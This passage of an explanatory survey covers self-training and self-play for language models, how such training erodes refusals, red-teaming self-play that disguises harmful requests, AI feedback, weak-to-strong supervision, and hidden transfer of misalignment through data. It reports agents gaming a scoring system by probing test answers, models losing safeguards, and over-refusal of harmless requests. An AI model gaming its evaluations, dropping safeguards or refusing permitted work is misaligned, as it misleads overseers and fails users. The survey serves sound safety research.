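Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, investigated what causes such differences. They trained Qwen and Llama models with very few problems, with partly wrong answer keys, and with rewards from the models' own outputs. Qwen models improved under all three conditions in maths and science, which their pretraining had covered well. Llama models mostly failed to generalise, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

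The models that failed learned their training problems too quickly. Trained on only eight maths problems with correct answers, a Qwen model specialised in maths needed 302 steps to get close to its maximum training reward, and its score on a separate maths test rose by about 30 percentage points. A Llama model needed 55 steps and gained 11 points. The Llama models had memorised answers without learning how to reach them. Rahman and colleagues found that the intermediate steps of their reasoning often failed to support the final answer. A lack of exploration doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama models kept producing varied answers.

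Fine-tuning on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning fixed much of this, while fine-tuning on the solutions alone did not. Further pretraining on maths strengthened the effect. After both steps, a small Llama base model improved under all three conditions where it had previously failed. Weak rewards may therefore be enough for a model that already reasons well, but someone has to supply the worked reasoning first.

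### Rewards from outside the model

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A program can test a proposed integral by comparing numbers at a few points, and the proof checker Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician years to find. Ordinary text can also provide a reward if the model has to reason before predicting what comes next, since the prediction can be checked against the document. He et al. expect such rewards to last longer than intrinsic ones because a checker doesn't become less reliable as the model changes. Yang et al. argue more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the easier it is to exploit.

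Direct evidence is limited so far. He et al. trained a model on a number puzzle, such as making 46 from 25, 7 and 3 (25 + 7 × 3). The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it reached the target. After about 200 steps, it began to write wrong expressions that its own check accepted, which made the rewards less accurate. Their accuracy later recovered, and the model's true score rose throughout, ending well above that of a model trained on a confidence reward. The score of a version that had already learned to follow instructions rose from over 60% to over 80%.

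The model was still checking its own answers here, which helped because checking the sum is much easier than finding it. The result may not carry over to tasks where a model is no better at spotting mistakes than at avoiding them.

### Models that write their own problems

A model that trains for long enough also runs out of useful problems. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that beat the average, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts are all right or all wrong. When a model succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its rewards is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves about half the time, and this set changes as the model improves.

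In proposer-solver self-play, one role writes problems for the other. Absolute Zero uses a single model for both roles and starts without any human-written problems. As Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the proposer writes coding tasks, such as predicting what a program will output or working out what input it received. A computer runs the code to find the correct answer. The proposer earns a reward for problems the solver can learn from, and the solver earns one for correct answers. Training maximises the sum of the two,

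$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r^{\text{propose}} + \lambda\, r^{\text{solve}} \right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of solving relative to proposing.

R-Zero trains the solver on its own majority-vote answers, without running any code. It rewards the proposer for problems on which the solver's answers are about 50% consistent, and penalizes repetitive problems. The weakness is that the majority answer is least likely to be right when the solver is evenly split. In Absolute Zero, the answer comes from running code, so it is correct however uncertain the solver was.

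Absolute Zero improves ability. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model's score on a standard maths test from 54% to 73%, although the model trained only on code. However, a program that checks code doesn't test whether the model still refuses to help someone write a virus.

### What happens to safety

Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after Absolute Zero training. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and SALAD-Bench contains over 21,000. The last column covers 160 requests for malicious code, which the researchers gave only to the coding models.

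| Starting model | Maths test | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals to write malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 65% → 74% | 64% → 60% | 75% → 69% | – |
| 14B base | 66% → 76% | 65% → 57% | 78% → 71% | – |
| 7B coding | 54% → 73% | 71% → 64% | 82% → 73% | 31% → 1% |
| 14B coding | 55% → 79% | 67% → 61% | 73% → 68% | 33% → 5% |

The safety losses on general requests were moderate, but these models had never been very safe. The coding models almost stopped refusing to write malicious code, the kind of request closest to what they had practised. When the researchers repeated the training on the two smaller models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

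They saw a similar change in SEAgent, a system that learns to operate a computer by setting itself increasingly difficult tasks. Before this training, it refused a request to hide a horrific picture in an ordinary video to frighten viewers. Afterwards, it opened an image editor and began the task. Its overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 40% to 55%, though the rate fell in one of the ten categories and stayed at zero in another.

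*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested models that started with much stronger safeguards. These were small chat versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, which refused between 96% and 99% of 520 harmful requests before being trained for 500 steps with either Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, which builds on majority voting. Refusal rates had already fallen by 15 to 20 percentage points after 200 steps, and they ended at about 70–75%. Most of the loss came early, but refusals kept falling with longer training. When one model's training was continued for 5,000 steps, its refusal rate dropped to 61%.

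### Why harmless practice weakens refusals

The data is an obvious possible cause of the decline in safety, since nobody had reviewed the problems the models wrote for themselves. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from one of the 7-billion-parameter coding models and found only ordinary programming, with nothing explicitly harmful. They then fine-tuned the original model directly on the problems it had solved correctly, without reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52%, whereas self-play had lowered it to 63.5%.

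Harmful data and reinforcement learning itself are therefore both unlikely causes. Shao and colleagues suggest the pressure to succeed at the task may be the root cause, though they call the experiment preliminary. Minder and colleagues' models also lost some of their safeguards after harmless training on chemistry.

Neither study compared self-training with an equal amount of reinforcement learning on problems written by people, so the experiments show that safety declines during self-training, but not that it declines more than it would with human-written problems. The two methods may differ in practice because developers who write or choose the problems can include some about safety, while self-training covers only what its designers thought to reward.

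Some evidence about the mechanism comes from agents whose parameters never change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes on past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task. Although all the notes came from harmless tasks, GPT-4o's rate of compliance with harmful requests in a web browser rose from 37% to 51% when it used them. When the notes were replaced with equally long but uninformative instructions, the rate was 38%, so prompt length does not explain the increase.

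When Zhao and colleagues reviewed cases where an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, most of the notes involved gave procedures for completing tasks. Notes from successful tasks are all examples of acting rather than declining. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to turn down harmless requests. Self-training may have the same bias. Refusing a coding problem never earns a reward, so a model that practises only coding problems gets thousands of lessons in completing whatever it is asked to do. This is only an analogy, however, since Zhao and colleagues didn't train any models.

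Later safety training restores only part of the safety a model loses by training itself. Shao and colleagues trained one self-taught model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the 64% it had before it trained itself.

### Anchoring the features behind refusal

Liu, Fu and Ho tried to prevent the loss by finding the parts of a model that produce refusals and holding them in place while the rest of the model trains. They used transcoders, which are small networks that translate the activity of each layer into a long list of features, most of them inactive for any given text. For a harmful request $x$, each feature $f$ gets a score for its contribution to a refusal:

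$$\alpha_f(x) = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid x)}{\partial f(x)} \cdot f(x).$$

The fraction measures how much a small increase in the feature would raise the log-probability of refusing. Multiplying it by the feature's current activity gives the score, so a fraction of 0.3 and an activity of 2 give a score of 0.6. Features with a high average score form the safety circuit. The researchers identified a circuit for each of three collections of harmful prompts and kept the features the circuits shared, which were between 1.2% and 1.8% of all features.

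In a direct test of this result, switching off these features in the Llama model reduced refusals from 96% to 49%, whereas changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The circuit matters, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests without it, so other parts must contribute too.

During self-training, a penalty then discourages changes to the circuit. In

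$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{original circuit activity} \,\|\, \text{current circuit activity}\big),$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual objective, which training maximizes, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor penalty. With this penalty, all three models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests and learned about as much as they did without it. The table shows two harder tests on Gemma models.

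| Test | Refusals without anchor | Refusals with anchor | Ability without anchor | Ability with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| 2 billion parameters, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

Adding a separate safety reward model to the training also slowed the loss of refusals, but it reduced the gains in ability.

These results are strong, but there are some reasons for caution. The paper gives $\lambda$ as both 0.1 and 0.8, and it reports 69.85% for two different models, so at least one of its figures may be a mistake. It says only that the anchored model refused fewer than 18% of harmless requests, and a rate close to that would annoy most users. The paper also proves a bound on how much refusals change if the circuit stays nearly fixed, but the proof assumes that refusals depend mainly on the circuit. More fundamentally,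 the anchor preserves the kind of refusals used to find it, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve honesty or stop a model from cheating on its task.

### Self-play aimed at safety

Developers can also use self-play to make a model safer. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts from a plain request and rewrites it. Half the requests are harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, and the attacker tries to get these past the defender's safeguards. The other half are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious so that the defender wrongly refuses. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes. A separate model, WildGuard, judges whether the request and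 the reply were harmful and whether the defender refused.

If $r$ is the judge's score for an attack $a$ and a reply $d$, the core of the game is

$$\min_{\text{attacker}} \; \max_{\text{defender}} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(a, d)\,].$$

A refusal scores 0 and a harmful reply scores less than 0. At equilibrium, neither the attacker nor the defender can do better by changing strategy. If any prompt still drew a harmful reply, the defender could do better by refusing, so at equilibrium the defender must be safe against every prompt. This guarantee covers only what the judge recognises as harmful. Actual training also adds other rewards and may not reach an equilibrium.

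Attacks succeeded much less often, but some still worked. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate fell from 74% to 37% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 68% to 21% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, comes from undisguised requests to Llama, where the rate started at only 6%. Against an automated attacker that plans over several turns, the Qwen model still failed 66% of the time, down from 76%.

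Self-play worked better than training against a fixed collection of attacks, which left the Qwen model at 51% on the disguised requests. It also made the attacker's tactics more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attempts, whereas in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The Qwen model still answered 97% of harmless requests written to look harmful, down from 99%. It also stayed generally helpful, but only because its training included ordinary conversations that the original model had written. Without them, its score on a test of everyday instructions fell from 37 to 21. Llama's score on that test fell somewhat even with the conversations.

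TriPlay-RL, by Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), trains the evaluator as well as the attacker and the defender, updating each in turn. Training starts from only 200 harmful requests and nine ways of disguising them. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal, and 1 for a reply that is both safe and useful. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 32% to 5% on one test and from 14% to 4% on another. The model's scores in maths, science and programming hardly changed.

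A judge that learns alongside the models it scores could drift with them. Yang and colleagues warn that models which adapt to one another can keep improving by their own measure while performance on independent tests stalls or declines. Tan and colleagues guard against this by training the judge on the majority vote of several other safety models. Liu, Jiang and colleagues show that a Self-RedTeam defender trained with a different judge also did better on most tests scored by WildGuard, so the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks.

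Both methods ultimately get their scores from models that other developers trained to recognise harm, so neither is self-rewarding in the way that majority voting is. Code can be checked by running it, but there is no equivalent test for harmfulness. Both groups also trained for safety alone, without self-play on maths or programming at the same time. Their results show that a model can become safer by practising against itself, but not that it would stay safe through the kind of training that weakened refusals in the other experiments.

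## Can feedback from another model replace human feedback?

Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL use a model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Researchers call this AI feedback, because the model makes a judgement a person would otherwise make. Developers also use AI feedback to rank answers for preference training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a newer use, in which a model grades answers against written criteria on tasks that no program can check.

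### Constitutional AI

The method began with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic had been paying people to say which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmful. Bai and colleagues kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with 16 written principles. They started from a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, and proceeded as follows:

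1. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful. When a user wanted to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app for the purpose.
2. The model receives a principle chosen at random and criticises its own answer. In this case it wrote that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts.
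4. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, plus helpful answers to ordinary requests.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, and picks A or B.
6. The developers train a reward model on these choices and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

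The labels in step 5 are probabilities. If the feedback model gives A three times the probability of B, the label is 75% for A, and the reward model learns to score A higher by $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ points. When feedback models reasoned in writing first, their labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, which made the assistant's responses extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited those labels to between 40% and 60%, which kept the target gap in scores to at most 0.41 points.

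Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human harm labels, and it hardly ever dodged a question. However, the comparison favoured the new method because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones. The people who wrote the older labels had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a clearer statement of what the developers wanted. This is still an advantage of written principles, since developers can change a sentence much more easily than collect tens of thousands of new labels.

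People also had to check how the model applied the principles. After too much training, the assistant became harsh with users or added stock phrases to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They describe their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and think a wider group should write them in future.

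### Comparing AI labels with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models at Google using preference labels from either humans or a larger PaLM 2. Human evaluators then compared the trained models with the models they started from.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
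| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on new pairs of summaries | 74% | 79% |
| Estimated price per label | $0.06 | $0.67 |

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse than those trained on human labels at predicting which answer a person would choose, yet they produced equally good assistants. Agreement with individual human choices is therefore an imperfect guide to a reward model's usefulness. Training on both kinds of label worked no better than training on human labels alone.

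Both cost estimates use 2023 prices. The AI estimate uses GPT-4's rates, although PaLM 2 produced the labels, and includes reading each pair twice. The human estimate is for a general annotation service and excludes the cost of training annotators or hiring experts.

AI labels have since become routine. Nobody ranked the preference pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, and Anthropic has Claude rank responses using its constitution. But equal results on short summaries don't show that AI labels are as good as human ones on every task. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites work in which basic AI feedback made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. In Wen and colleagues' tests with Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels still worked better than the same number of labels the model wrote itself, largely because of hard questions.

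### When the judge and the student are the same model

In a self-rewarding model, one model writes the answers and also grades them. Lee and colleagues tested a simple version for helpful conversation, with the same saved copy of PaLM 2 as both the judge and the starting point for the student. For each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the judge gives a probability to every mark from 1 to 10, and the reward is based on the average:

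$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x).$$

If the judge assigns a 50% probability to a mark of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 5, the answer's score is the weighted average, 6.9. After training, people preferred the student's replies to those of the starting model 66% of the time. A model can evidently distinguish better answers from worse ones well enough to improve on its usual output, at least in ordinary conversation.

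The judge in this experiment never changed, whereas in a full self-rewarding loop the trained student becomes the judge for the next round. The next labels will be better if training also improves the student's judgement, but if the student has learned to overrate long or confident answers, it will also overrate them as the judge. ConsistRM's judges improved after training on their own votes, which is some evidence that judgement can improve this way, but the average gain was less than three points and the tests had known answers. Rewards based on majority votes or confidence carry a similar risk of reinforcing a model's existing mistakes.

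### A weak model supervising a strong one

If AI systems become much more capable than people, human supervisors will be weaker than the systems they supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogy to this at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

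$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do, as in unsupervised elicitation. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that favored confident predictions by the student raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for training reward models, which is the task closest to AI feedback.

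*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the student's performance depends heavily on the supervisor's accuracy and on how well the supervisor's confidence matches that accuracy. According to the analysis, a student trained for too long also starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

Chat preferences were also the main task in Anthropic's 2026 experiment, where Claude agents recovered nearly all of the gap and human researchers less than a quarter. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine agents worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on new maths and coding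 data, so cheating doesn't explain all of its success, but another of the agents' methods failed on code. The method that made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4 had recovered 78% of the gap on the original data, less than the best method.

### Keeping the labels most likely to be right

A weak supervisor is more useful if developers can tell which of its labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small classifier to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its answers was correct. They trained the classifier on one set of questions with known answers, applied it to other sets, and kept only the labels it rated highest.

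A 14-billion-parameter student trained on trusted labels from a supervisor that scored 52.6% on general knowledge reached 87.1%, compared with 87.0% after training on correct labels and 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. The student had scored 79.4% before any training, so by the PGR formula it had already recovered 78% of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score. On that measure, trusted labels recovered 101% of the possible improvement and random weak labels 87%. However, the classifier worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

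A paper from March 2026 applies a similar idea to preferences. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained models with at most 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a set of human preference labels. These small models then labelled the other 70% of the pairs to train a larger model. If the small model $\pi_w$ gives the better answer $y^+$ and the worse answer $y^-$ different scores, the pair counts in training with weight

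$$C = 2\left[\sigma\big(\pi_w(x,y^+) - \pi_w(x,y^-)\big) - 0.5\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Comparisons with close scores have little influence, since a score difference of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, while a difference of 3 gives 0.91.

Larger models trained on the small models' weighted labels usually did better than ones trained on all the human labels. Averaged over four data sets, the success rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 70.6%, compared with 65.1% using human labels. For a smaller OPT model, the rates were 68.8% and 66.4%. This is surprising, because the small models agreed with human labels only 63% to 69% of the time. One possible explanation is that people's choices on close pairs are mostly noise, and the weights reduce the influence of those pairs. If so, training on human labels might improve just as much with the same weights.

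There is also some doubt about the measure of success, which is how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than those of the same model before preference training. That earlier version had already learned from answers chosen by the same labeller, human or AI, so the percentages for human and AI feedback may have different baselines. No people judged the results, and the researchers ran each experiment once.

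### Shared blind spots and favoured styles

Human feedback is sometimes described as noisy but fairly unbiased, and AI feedback as less noisy but more biased. The difference matters because random errors average out. If 101 people each judge a question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But asking one model the same question 101 times won't correct a mistake it makes consistently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort the goal of training.

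Human raters have consistent biases, as AI judges do. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and in Lee and colleagues' experiments, human and AI feedback both made summaries about a fifth longer. The stronger objection to AI judges is that a single model may label all the data, so nobody with a different outlook ever contradicts it. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones.

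Developers can correct some biases once they know about them. Lee and colleagues found that which answer came first influenced their judge models, especially the small ones, so they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. This works because everyone agrees that the order shouldn't matter.

Style is harder to correct for. A judge might favour answers that read like its own, and a student from the same model family could then score higher without becoming more helpful. One way to check is to have a different evaluator assess the trained student. When Lee and colleagues trained a model with itself as the judge, human evaluators still preferred the trained version, so it hadn't only learned to match the judge's preferences. Self-RedTeam passed a weaker version of this check, since training with one judge also improved most of its scores from another.

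Neither check would catch an error that people share with the judge. The 2026 review mentions methods that combine many AI labels with a few good human ones to recover human preferences, but these methods treat the human labels as the standard. Burns and colleagues are cautious about their own results because future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones, and so may imitate their supervisors' errors more readily than the students in these experiments did. The students' pretraining data also included plenty of human-level work on the same tasks, and there may be no such examples for tasks beyond human ability.

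### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data written by a model can carry traits that nobody can see in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a teacher model to love owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and kept only the correctly formatted lists. A student trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

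Misalignment can spread the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, then had it solve school maths problems. They kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of bad intent. A student trained on this reasoning gave misaligned replies, some recommending murder, to neutral questions about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), an earlier summary of the work, Cloud and colleagues report that neither AI classifiers nor their own reading of the data could reliably detect the traits.

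They also prove a theorem that helps explain the effect. In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher takes a small step $\Delta_T$ that makes it better at some goal, such as preferring owls. This changes its outputs on every subject slightly, by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ describes how the outputs depend on the parameters. A student that learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error takes a step $\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top}J\Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. Then

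$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's direction and nearly always moves partly along it, whatever the subject of the data. If the two models started with different parameters, $J$ would differ between them and the result might not hold. In Cloud and colleagues' language-model experiments, traits passed reliably only between models with the same starting point, or probably the same one in the case of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

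Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is too fragile to matter much. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small addition to them. The researchers found that traits transferred only when this addition was of intermediate size, and not when they fine-tuned the whole model. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student model, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves 98% of the time under that prompt but 1% of the time under one that called it Qwen.

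Later work weakens the first part of this argument. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusted the speed of learning separately for each size of addition and found that the smallest ones transferred traits best. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a teacher told to love cats, a student with the smallest addition chose cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Other ways of restricting how much a model can change also strengthened the effect. Full fine-tuning did pass on the trait when given far more data. Developers often use such restrictions to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much, but they can't assume the restrictions will also block hidden traits.

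Feng and colleagues also tested a version closer to AI feedback, in which the teacher writes nothing and only scores existing pairs of answers. The score measures how much more the teacher would prefer the better answer if it were instructed to hold some bias. A student trained on the highest-scoring pairs can pick up the bias. The researchers chose these pairs to convey one trait, so an ordinary judge with a slight bias would probably have a weaker effect.

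Using a teacher from a different model family reduces the risk but may not remove it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between families. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer of simple preferences between small Pythia and OLMo models, which differ in design and training data.

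Most of these experiments used simple traits, such as a favourite animal, and Cloud and colleagues say that more complex traits need further study. They recommend that safety evaluations examine where a model and its training data came from as well as how the model behaves. Checking these origins matters most when developers use one version of a model to write or select training data for the next. The two versions often share a base model, so a fault in the old one could pass to the new one through data that looks harmless.

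## Would a system that only predicts be safer?

A fault in an assistant's values matters most when the assistant acts on them. Some researchers would therefore keep the model as a predictor rather than build an agent, which chooses its outputs to bring about some result. An ideal predictor estimates what is true or what will happen, regardless of what people do with the estimate. People, or simple programs they can inspect, would choose what to do and act.

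### Getting useful work from a predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes this case for pretrained language models. It compares them to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The "cameras" are the whole procedure developers use to collect text from the internet. The model treats a prompt as text that has turned up in the collection, infers what kind of world would have produced it, and predicts what comes next.

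A user could therefore describe a situation in which people would produce something valuable, such as research on AI alignment, and ask for the result. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists, which is what a real document with that title would probably say. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote a report that claimed to present a full solution. They couldn't tell whether this was the best solution the model could offer. Because a prompt can specify only what the camera shows, a user can ask for a report that claims to solve alignment but has no direct way to ask for a correct one.

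Hubinger and colleagues still consider this the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models. Prediction is a simple objective, so they think training is more likely to produce a system that really predicts than one that has a more complicated intended goal. They also assume that the model makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without choosing early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Otherwise, it might try to make the world more predictable.

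### Predicting a dangerous author

A harmless predictor can still produce dangerous text if it predicts what a dangerous author would write. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by two exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was most likely played by a computer. As AI systems improve, a request for outstanding research may likewise lead a model to predict what an AI system would write.

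Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems write 0.1% of research reports. The chance of writing a report as good as the prompt describes is one in a million for a person and one in a hundred for an AI system. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an AI system wrote such a report is about 91%. If some of the AI systems the model considers plausible authors are deceptive, it may predict a "solution" designed to manipulate whoever reads it. The prediction could do harm even if it isn't very accurate. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust even a human researcher who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

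They had some evidence that models already made such inferences. GPT-3.5 ended one article about the future of AI with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." But that model had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, which may have encouraged it to describe itself as an AI.

Predicting the work of future AI systems is safe if those systems are going to be safe, but then the method wasn't needed. If they are going to be dangerous, so are the predictions. Hubinger and colleagues would therefore ask the system to predict the work of people, preferably in a world without advanced AI. But a request for something people could plausibly write today won't bring out abilities beyond theirs, and a request for something they almost certainly couldn't write makes strange explanations for how the text came to exist more likely.

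Hubinger and colleagues would rather the model didn't predict an AI system at all. Developers of chat assistants do the opposite when they have the model continue the words of an AI character. Tice and colleagues tried to make this safer by adding text about well-behaved AI systems to the training data.

### Predictions that change the outcome

People act on forecasts, so a forecast can make itself true. Suppose a trusted system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 5%, customers leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw it and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy alone can't settle which one the system publishes, and a system free to choose between them would be choosing how likely the bank is to fail. This problem is different from self-fulfilling misalignment, in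 which a model picks up bad behaviour from text about AI.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the condition for such a forecast as

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the model's estimate of the probability of $y$ given $x$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the forecast it releases. The term "do" means that someone sets the released value to $q$ and the model accounts for the effects. The bank example has two solutions, 5% and 90%. Other situations have none, for example when people always act to prove the forecast wrong.

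One remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever read its answer, which gives 5% for the bank. This forecast can be wrong once people do read it. The alternative is to have a separate program choose among all the self-consistent forecasts by a rule that people have written and can audit, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm. The choice still affects the world, but people can now see how it is made.

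A related problem arises when a model recognises its own writing in the prompt. Whatever it writes next is then a correct prediction of what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem anyway, because a model that predicts itself in this way is useless as a product.

### Separating what people say from what is true

Hubinger and colleagues suggest marking training text with its true date and web address, so that a prompt can ask for text from a reliable source. Scientist AI, a proposal for a new kind of predictor, goes further by separating claims from facts. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a system with two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Each theory has the weight

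$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{data}) \propto 2^{-L} \, P(\text{data} \mid \text{theory}),$$

where $L$ is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that needs 10 extra bits to describe a hidden agenda starts with 1,024 times less weight, so it has to explain the data much better to compete. This distribution over theories, and the answers it implies, make up the Bayesian posterior.

Averaging also makes the system more cautious. If a drug is harmless under one theory but has a 40% chance of injuring the patient under an equally good one, the system reports a 20% chance of injury. A system trained in the ordinary way could settle on either theory and report 0% or 40%.

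The 2026 paper proposes training data that presents direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something. For instance, a page from the Flat Earth Society becomes the statement that its FAQ said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. That statement is true even though the claim it reports is false. For every such record, the system must also give a probability to a hidden variable, which is whether the claim itself is true. A component called the Explainer proposes these variables and other possible causes, such as the author's motives.

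As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten web pages discuss whether a supplement prevents colds. Companies that sell the supplement wrote nine of them and say it does. An independent laboratory that is right 90% of the time wrote the tenth and says it doesn't. Before reading the pages, the system gives a 20% chance that the supplement prevents colds.

A text predictor asked whether the supplement works could reasonably put 90% on "yes", because nine pages out of ten say so. For a system that estimates the truth, the question is how much more likely each page would be if the claim were true. Sellers would say yes in either case, so their pages change nothing. The laboratory would wrongly say no 10% of the time if the claim were true, and rightly say no 90% of the time if it were false. The odds are therefore

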